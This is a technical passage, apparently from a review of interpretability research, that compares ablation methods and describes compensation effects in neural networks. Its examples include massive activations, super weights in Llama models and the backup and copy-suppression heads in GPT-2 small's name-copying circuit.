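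A skipped layer can also matter less than expected because the next layer would have removed part of its contribution. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured this with the cosine between the contributions of two layers, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. By comparison, two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, would rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.03. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In the models whose training history was available, it developed gradually.

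Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by multiplying the earlier layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew roughly in proportion to the factor. At 0, which gives the next layer the same input as skipping the earlier layer, the cosine between the two layers' contributions became positive, most strongly in early layers. The next layer was then writing partly in the missing layer's direction. They suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer selectively removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

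Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a less selective explanation. They removed the previous layer's contribution from the input of the next MLP layer and split the MLP's output along that direction into what it writes regardless of the contribution and how much less it writes when the contribution is present, which they call *damping*. In the language model OLMo-1B, the first stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 of the contribution's size throughout training, while damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304. With damping at 0.304, the next MLP replaces about 0.3 of a skipped contribution, so about 0.7 of it is still missing if attention doesn't change. The positive cosine doesn't require a special response to a missing layer either, because it is what the next layer writes in that direction when nothing there damps it.

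The damping comes from the activation function. In the MLP layers of most recent models, each neuron multiplies the value it reads by a gate, and a closed gate is slightly negative rather than zero. A neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open therefore subtracts a little of that direction when its gate is closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the previous layer's contribution at a different word, which the MLP has no reason to correct, was damped at least as strongly. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate. The average cosine between neighbouring layers went from −0.184 to +0.021, while the same training with the usual gate left it at −0.170. Some of the compensation for a skipped layer is thus a general shrinking of whatever the next layer reads, which requires no duplicate of the missing layer's computation.

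### Disturbances of the same size

If a network shrinks changes in almost any direction, the effect of removing a layer might depend only on the size of the resulting change and where it enters. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tests this on an image classifier whose later blocks use either attention or *Mamba*, which passes information along the sequence of image patches through a running memory. The experiments used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on which the smallest version of the model is 82.2% accurate.

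The study replaced each block's output with its average over 256 images and left the rest of the layer in place. This mean ablation adds a change $\Delta$, the average minus the actual output, to the stream. Each control adds a different change at the same point. For example, if $\Delta = (3, -1, 2)$, shuffling its entries might give $(-1, 2, 3)$ and flipping some signs might give $(3, 1, -2)$. All three vectors have the same size.

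| Control | What it preserves | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled entries | Size of the change at every image patch, and where it enters | Which entry receives which value, and so the link to what the block computed |
| Random sign flips | The same, plus the magnitude of each entry | The direction; about half the entries stay as they were, which makes it a weaker control |
| Output from another image | The block's natural range of outputs | The image the output belongs to, and also the size, which is about 1.4 times larger |

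Removing a single block from the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled controls lowered it by nearly the same amount for each block, with an average difference of only 0.016 points across the twelve blocks. The first attention block looked the most important, with a loss of 1.13 points, but shuffling its change lowered accuracy by 1.29 points and flipping signs lowered it by 1.35. The loss depended heavily on where the change entered the network. Removing one attention block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while removing a Mamba block whose change was about the same size relative to the stream lowered it by 0.08. Ranking blocks by ablation damage would therefore mostly rank how fragile each position in the network is.

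The controls can detect when a block's content matters. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier with only attention layers, removing the second layer's attention output lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, while shuffling it lowered accuracy by 5.4. In the first layer, removal lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points and shuffling by 10.1, probably because shuffling moved large values into entries that are normally small. In MambaVision, small absolute differences between removal and control are to be expected, because removing its blocks does so little damage. Relative to that damage, content mattered about as much as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

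However, the size of the changes does not explain why the losses are so small. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. If the network tolerated small disturbances until their total grew too large, shuffled changes of the same sizes should compound just as steeply. They lowered accuracy by 4.2 points with a separate shuffle for each block. A shared shuffle, which preserves how the blocks' changes line up with one another, lowered it by 7.8 points, about 2.5 times the sum of its separate losses. The remaining blocks therefore compensate for a missing one in a way that depends on what they compute. The experiment measured accuracy and how far the stream moved overall, so it doesn't distinguish blocks that already carried the same information from blocks that changed their output in response.

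### From little damage to unimportant

Skipping a layer can appear harmless even when the layer does something useful. For example, suppose a model ranks "Rome" above "Paris" by 4 logits, and "Rome" stays on top when we skip layer 5. Layer 5 may do nothing useful, but the result has several other possible explanations, and they need different tests.

Layers 5 and 9 might duplicate each other, each independently adding 2 to the lead for the same reason. Skipping either one leaves a lead of 2 and doesn't change the prediction, while skipping both leaves a tie. When only one is skipped, no later layer changes its output, so the total effect equals the direct effect of −2.

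If layer 9 compensated for layer 5, it would behave like $u_2$ in the four-neuron network and contribute only when layer 5 is removed. The total effect of removing layer 5 would then be smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues detected compensation by comparing the two effects layer by layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B.

The layer might also do work that these particular inputs don't require. Lad and colleagues caution that averages over many tokens can hide effects on specific kinds of token. Csordás and colleagues chose math problems for their tests because, they report, earlier studies of skipping and reordering layers found models robust on most tasks but consistently less so on math. In MambaVision, removing the first Mamba block did only 0.08 points more damage than the shuffled control on clean photographs, a difference within the margin of error, but 4.1 points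 more on photographs with added noise. Tests on clean images alone would have given little reason to think that the block's particular computation mattered.

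## Setting a single extreme activation to zero

Zeroing four numbers in the residual stream of Meta's Llama 2 7B lowers the model's performance to chance, whereas skipping a middle layer of a language model usually does modest damage.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found these extreme activations by plotting the magnitude of every entry in the residual stream while the model read short sentences. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries stood out. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The researchers call an activation *massive* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

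Massive activations always occupy the same few *channels*, or entries of the stream's vector. In Llama 2 7B these are channels 1415 and 2533, and their values are extreme only at the first token and at the first period or line break. The massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

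Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and in the larger Llama 2 13B it rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no damage.

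### The weight behind them

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the extreme values back to individual weights. An MLP layer ends with a matrix $W$, the *down-projection*, which maps the outputs $x_k$ of its neurons to the channels of the stream:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\, x_k .$$

If one neuron's output and one weight are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum, and $y_j \approx W_{jk}\, x_k$, so one run on a single prompt is enough to find the weight. Yu and colleagues looked for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection spike, and took $k$ from the position of the input spike and $j$ from the position of the output spike. They then removed that weight and repeated the search until the extreme activations had mostly disappeared. Most models had at most three of these *super weights*. The one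 in Llama 2 7B writes to channel 2533, one of the two channels that Sun and colleagues identified.

Their main test used the original Llama 7B, which has one super weight.

| Change to Llama 7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

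Zeroing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but reversed only about a tenth of the increase in log perplexity, which models are trained to minimize. The shrunken activation therefore explains only part of the damage. A likely source of the rest is the other positions in the text, because the model uses the same weight at every token, while the restored activation occurs at only a few.

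Without the weight, the model's predictions shifted toward common function words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the ablated model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models and confirmed the collapse in each. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. They also zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five newer models that had no published coordinates. This had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B. They conclude that the phenomenon does not extend to all language models, but they did not apply the activation-based search to the newer models, so their experiment supports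 only the narrower conclusion that a weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight.

### From the weight to the output

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out most of the remaining steps in Llama and Qwen models. In these models each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of its normalized input $h$, and one of them first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU. At the tokens that develop massive activations, this function barely changes its input. The output in an extreme channel $k$ is then approximately

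$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 ,$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two sets of reading weights of neuron $i$ and $s$ is a direction that all the extreme channels share. The super weight is an unusually large $W_{ki}$, which makes $\lambda_k$ large. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output, and since the channels share one trigger, they spike together and in a fixed ratio. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger down further, to a single input channel whose position is fixed for each model.

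Almost any token triggers the spike when it comes first. The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention head puts all its weight on that token. The attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, which pushes the token toward $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produces a massive activation when placed first.

The residual stream carries the spike forward. Later layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these channels, until one or a few layers near the end cancel the spike by adding the opposite values.

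Before each attention layer, normalization turns the spike into a nearly constant vector. The four extreme magnitudes in Llama 2 7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two have almost the same ratio as the last two, as one would expect if each pair belongs to one token. Dividing either pair by the root mean square of its 4,096-entry vector gives about 55 and 33. The same division shrinks an entry of median size to between 0.004 and 0.014, so the attention heads read almost nothing that distinguishes the two tokens.

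An attention head divides its attention by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each available position. The keys of the spiking tokens are almost the same in every text, so a head can learn queries that match them by default. A spiking token then becomes an *attention sink*, a token that attracts a large share of attention whatever it means. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the spiking tokens contribute almost the same vector at every later position, so the head in effect adds a constant to the stream.

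Removing the spike should therefore remove the sink, and in Llama 3 8B it does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) zeroed what the first MLP layer writes at the first token, and no sink formed in any later layer. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) held the three most extreme channels at zero or at their median throughout the same model. The first token's average share of attention fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, and the difference was spread thinly over the other tokens. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 3.2 to 14.1. This is worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 11.8 with the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

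Li's results for GPT-2 and Pythia do not fit this causal chain. The same intervention left the sinks in place in these models but more than doubled their losses. Applying it to random channels as a control raised the loss by at most 0.18. The extreme channels therefore matter in these models too, but through some other mechanism. Li used only eight sequences, but effects this large are unlikely to be noise.

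A language model can perform well without such large activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding a second normalization at the output of each layer reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the proportion of attention sinks barely changed and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. The catastrophic ablation results show how much a trained network depends on its massive activations, but other networks evidently learn to work with much smaller ones.

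### Zero compared with the mean

Sun and colleagues (2024) also replaced the massive activations with their average values, computed from 100 other texts. Llama 2 7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47, and its accuracy fell only from 68.95% to 68.94%.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for eight of them.

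| Model | Clean run | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the extreme values to their mean was harmless in all eight models, while the damage from setting them to zero ranged from negligible to enormous. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, zeroing changed perplexity by less than 1%. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The best predictor they found was that models whose extreme values rise abruptly, stay flat and fall abruptly tend to be damaged more, but Gemma 7B does not follow this pattern.

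Li's large losses in GPT-2 do not contradict these results, because the interventions differ. Owen and colleagues zeroed only the massive activations, once, in the layer where they first appear. Li overwrote whole channels at every position and between all layers, which also removed any ordinary information the channels carry at other positions.

A constant can replace the massive activations without any loss, so the model does not need their variation from text to text. Zeroing them does damage because the later layers rely on a large fixed value. Gemma 7B's result also suggests this. Its perplexity of 10²⁴ means that it typically gave the correct word a probability of about 10⁻²⁴, so it was confidently wrong. If it had only lacked information, it could have spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary, and its perplexity would have been no higher than the number of words in that vocabulary.

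Mean replacement preserves information about where massive activations occurred, because it is applied only at those positions. In Llama 2 7B, these include the first period as well as the first token. Owen and colleagues also computed separate averages for first tokens and later tokens, whose typical values differ greatly. Averaging over all positions instead can make mean ablation nearly the same as zero ablation. For example, if one token in a text of 4,096 has the value 2,557 in some channel and the others are near zero, the average is about 0.6.

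### States that no input produces

These channels are close to zero at most tokens, but without intervention the first token always has the spike, so the later layers have never processed a first token without it. An ablation can thus put a network into an unfamiliar state even when the replacement value is common for that channel.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates the two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input, and it can *spoof* the later layers, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination that no training input produced. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, the method uses the constant that does the least harm:

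$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with activation $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them.

By construction, no constant does less damage than the optimal constant $a^*$. Resample ablation can't do less damage on average either, because it draws a random replacement independently of the current input. Its expected damage is therefore an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing, because replacing the activation with $a^*$ already removes all its information about the input.

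In the earlier example, an activation is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and a neuron that reads it outputs its excess over 6. If the damage is the average squared error in that neuron's output, then it is 8 whether the activation is set to 0, set to its mean of 5, or resampled. Setting the activation to the optimal constant, which is also 8, makes the neuron output 2 on every input and reduces the damage to 4. Half of the damage from the other three methods is therefore spoofing. But no real input gives this activation the value 8, so an optimal replacement can itself be off-distribution, because it is chosen only to minimize damage.

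The paper compared the methods across all attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this account, spoofing causes most of the damage in the common methods. Researchers often consider the cleanest test on such tasks to be replacing activations with those from a carefully matched prompt. The ranking of components from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from that test, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

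Massive activations would have almost no importance under optimal ablation, since replacing them with their mean already does no damage. That result would correctly measure how little the network needs the information in them, but it would be misleading about whether they can be safely removed.

Even replacing an activation with a value from a real input can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from $(1, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, 1)$ produces $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. With enough such combinations, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. They also found that three common intervention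 methods all shifted the internal states of real networks away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift may not matter. If the next layer multiplies the state by $W$ and the shift $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's output is the same as before. The dangerous case is what Grant and colleagues call a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under the intervention. Their example has three neurons that read four activations:

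$$\begin{aligned}
n_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5),\\
n_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5),\\
n_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the first two neurons' activations is positive and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the state $(1,0,1,0)$ or $(0,1,1,0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1,1)$. The third neuron is on in all four states.

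A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. This changes the state $(0,0,1,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network does answer "A", but only because of the third neuron, which no natural input activates. The result can therefore mislead the researcher about how the network normally recognizes class A. The average of the two A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, turns all three neurons off, so the network answers "B", although it answers "A" for each state separately. Mean ablation can fail in the same way.

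In the earlier four-neuron network, $u_2$ is a hidden pathway. Its weighted sum in the clean network never exceeds −0.5, so it is off for every input, not only at $x = 1$. The compensation in that example is therefore not evidence about how the intact network processes any input.

Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which direction to patch, a training penalty that keeps the patched states close to natural states with the same intended content. In a Llama-based model, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural states without making the patches less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general test for which shifts are harmful. The penalty does not apply to plain zero ablation, which learns no direction.

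### The case for zero

Despite these problems, zero ablation is practical because it needs no reference data and applies to any component on any task. Every other method used here requires the experimenter to choose the texts to average over, the random draws, the optimizer's settings, or a set of matched prompts. Two groups that zero the same activation on the same inputs should get the same result up to rounding error, whereas groups that use the mean may disagree because they averaged over different texts or pooled positions differently.

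Zero is sometimes an ordinary value for an activation. A ReLU neuron that is usually off outputs zero on most inputs, so zeroing it when it fires gives the later layers a value they often receive from it.

Zero ablation is directly relevant to engineers who want to compress a model, because deleting a weight or a neuron replaces its contribution with zero. Yu and colleagues applied their results to compression by storing the super weight and the massive activation at higher precision while rounding everything else. This preserved more of the model's quality than ordinary rounding did.

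Zero ablation can detect a network's dependence on a constant activation, but mean ablation cannot, because it leaves the constant in place. If Sun and colleagues had used only mean ablation, four of the most important activations in Llama 2 7B would have seemed to have no effect. Running both takes little more work than running one. If zeroing an activation has a large effect and replacing it with its mean has a small one, this suggests that the network relies on the activation as a constant. If both have a large effect, this suggests that the network also uses how the activation varies between inputs.

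## Removing the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small

Mean ablation of massive activations does no harm because they hardly vary between texts. An attention head that copies a name from earlier in the sentence is useful only because its output varies, so replacing that output with its mean ought to hurt performance. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, removed three such heads at once from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The right name still scored higher than the wrong one, by almost the same margin as before.

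### The task and the replacement values

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*. To solve it, a model has to pick the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates, filled in random names, places and objects, and varied which name came first.

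They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences this logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Raising or lowering both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so a head can be very active on this task and still have no measured effect.

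Zero ablation gave noisy results, so Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of texts. They averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", where no name is the obvious continuation. Every sentence in the task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still carry that repetition, which is most of the information needed for the task. They also computed a separate average for each template so that the replacement preserved the grammar.

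Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that matter by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, a method of their own. They gave one head the output it has on the three-name sentence, held all other heads at their clean outputs, and recomputed the MLP layers and the normalization. Any resulting change in the logit difference reached the output without passing through another head. This effect is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier, which also holds the MLP layers fixed. After finding the heads that act on the output, they repeated the procedure to find the heads that act on those, and so on back to the first layer.

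### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

The search ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", copy information about the word before it, "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
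| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so mark the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At "to", read the mark at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
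| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the name movers comes from their weights as well as from patching. Wang and colleagues fed each head the vector of a single name, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the head's output, the two negative heads reached 98%, so these heads copy names as faithfully as the name movers do, but with the opposite sign.

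The researchers changed the information in the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When they patched in outputs from sentences with the first two names swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored "John". When they kept the position correct but randomized the repeated name, the logit difference fell only to 2.45. These heads therefore signal mainly the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

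If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text itself was not the cause.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They left the MLP layers intact, however, and those layers are necessary. Ablating all of them except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

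### Ablating the name movers

The name movers write most of the answer, so by the reasoning in the first section, ablating them should lower the logit difference by at least their direct contribution. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, it fell by only 5%, to about 3.4.

They then ran path patching again in the ablated model and compared each head's effect on the output with its effect in the clean model. Several heads that had contributed slightly to "Mary" were now the main contributors. The two negative heads opposed "Mary" less than before, and L10H7 now favoured it.

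Wang and colleagues used this second measurement to select the eight backup heads. They took the heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one mostly copies "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John".

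L9H0 and L9H7 are odd members of the group for another reason. Their output is exactly the same in both runs, because they sit in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third, and so receive the same input. They qualified because the criterion was the size of a head's effect after the ablation, not its growth. If their measured effect did grow, later MLP layers or the normalization must have treated the unchanged output differently. The other six heads can change their output, though the four in layer 10 can do so only in response to the loss of L9H6 and L9H9.

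The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues tested this in 2026 by ranking heads according to how much more their own ablation matters once a chosen set of heads is removed. When the chosen set was the three name movers, backup heads ranked above other heads with probability 0.941. When it was a random set whose removal did as much damage, the probability was 0.426, no better than guessing.

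A search of the clean model alone would have missed the backup heads. Wang and colleagues also assembled a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit's flaw showed only when they ablated the same heads in it and in the full model, and the full model did much better. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they removed whole groups or random sets of heads. But a search for the most revealing combinations found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

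### How L10H7 suppresses a copied word

On the name task, the negative heads look like a defect, because the word they push down is the right one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text, where it lowers the model's loss on average. They describe its main job in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
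2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the word's logit, which leaves room for "war".

The model does continue the phrase with "love" when L10H7 is ablated, as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the same work.

The second and third steps can be read from the weights. Let $u_i$ be the unembedding vector of token $i$, and $e_j$ the vector that the first MLP layer produces for token $j$. If the stream at the current position predicts token $i$, then, apart from normalization,

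$$\text{score for attending to } j = u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j, \qquad \text{change in the logit of } i \text{ from attending to } j = u_i^\top W_{OV}\, e_j ,$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are fixed products of the head's weights. Copy suppression requires the first quantity to be large and the second to be strongly negative when $i$ and $j$ are the same token. McDougall and colleagues checked the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match for a predicted token was the token itself. For 84.70%, attending to a token put that same token among the ten whose logits fell most.

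Weights show what a head can do, so the researchers also tested how much of its behaviour on real text this accounts for. They deleted everything L10H7 writes except the part that lowers the token it attends to, and kept even that only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the damage with that of mean-ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

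$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}} ,$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the ablated model's probabilities lie from the clean ones. The result was 76.9%.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the theory explains the head. The share explained is 45% when scored by the size of the change in loss at each token. The same filter preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last layers, which nobody considers copy suppressors. The qualitative claim has stronger support, since 80% of a sample of the positions where L10H7 reduces the loss most fitted all three steps.

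In the name task, the name movers carry out the first step by raising the logit of "Mary", a word already in the text. The negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name movers, the negative heads have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by giving the negative heads the input they would have received if the name movers had run on a three-name sentence. The gap between their attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10. A head that attends equally to both names lowers both logits by about the same amount, so its suppression barely changes the logit difference.

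This explains why L10H7's negative contribution to the answer shrinks towards zero, but not why Wang and colleagues measured a positive contribution. For that, the head would also have to do something else, such as lower "John" more than "Mary".

The trigger is also more complicated than the three steps suggest. Part of the name movers' output points along the unembedding vector of "Mary", and by the theory this part should draw the attention of L10H7. The part perpendicular to that vector mattered slightly more, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents.

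### Each head's share of the compensation

To measure how much each later head compensates, McDougall and colleagues recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference in the clean run, $x_c$, and after the ablation of the name movers, $y_c$. The share of head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i} (y_i - x_i)} ,$$

where the sum runs over the parts downstream of the name movers. If the normalization stays fixed and the sum includes every later part, the denominator is the indirect effect.

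Suppose there are three later heads with these invented contributions:

| Head | Clean run | Name movers ablated | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 67% |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 44% |
| R | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −11% |

Head P has the largest share of the compensation, although it works against the right answer in both runs. A share can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if other heads change in the opposite direction. Because shares are fractions of the compensation, not of the loss, a head with a 67% share may have made up for very little of the loss.

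The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together account for 39% of the compensation, so most of it comes from other later heads, including the backups. According to the researchers' analysis of the weights, the name movers' output makes the negative heads attend *more* to the name it promotes and the backup heads attend *less* to it. Without that output, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. They resemble $u_2$ in the four-neuron network, which $h_1$ kept switched off. It is unclear which part of the name movers' output suppresses them, since removing its component along the unembedding vector of "Mary" changed most backup heads very little.

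The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a word that earlier parts of the network predicted, less of that prediction remains for L11H10 to suppress. Ablating L10H7 therefore makes L11H10 suppress the word more, which accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss.

McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in other models. In GPT-2 medium, their weight test picked out two of the three heads that most oppose the answer on the name task, and some Pythia models contain weaker versions of such heads. They did not work out the mechanism in any of these models.

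### More support or less opposition

The total effect of an ablation can be small because a later part adds support for the answer or because a later part stops opposing it. The second case is *erasure*, in which a later part writes against what an earlier one wrote, so that removing the earlier part shrinks the opposition as well. The total effect alone cannot tell the two apart. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference directly, and compare a network with one backup head to a network with one opposing head:

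| | Backup head | Opposing head |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution in the clean run | 0 | −2 |
| Its contribution with the name movers ablated | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total effect of ablating the name movers | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Effect of ablating this head in the clean run | 0 | +2 |
| Effect of ablating this head as well, once the name movers are gone | −1.5 | +0.5 |

In both networks, the later head's contribution rises by 1.5, which halves the damage. Only the first network has a second source for the right name, and ablating its backup head too would expose the full loss of 3. In the second network, ablating the opposing head helps the right name in both runs, but less in the ablated run. The sign of the later head's contribution in each run distinguishes the two cases, and both signs occur in GPT-2 small.

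If a backup head takes over when the name movers are removed, the name movers are replaceable. But if an opposing head's effect weakens instead, that head had been cancelling part of what the name movers wrote, so their direct effect overstates their net contribution to the output.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, found a stronger interaction between the name movers and the negative heads than between the name movers and the backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that activation patching results in general include such interactions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the backup heads switch on at all, because in seven of the ten heads they could test, the head's contribution changed steadily with the strength of the name movers' signal.

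## Removing attention layers of Chinchilla 7B

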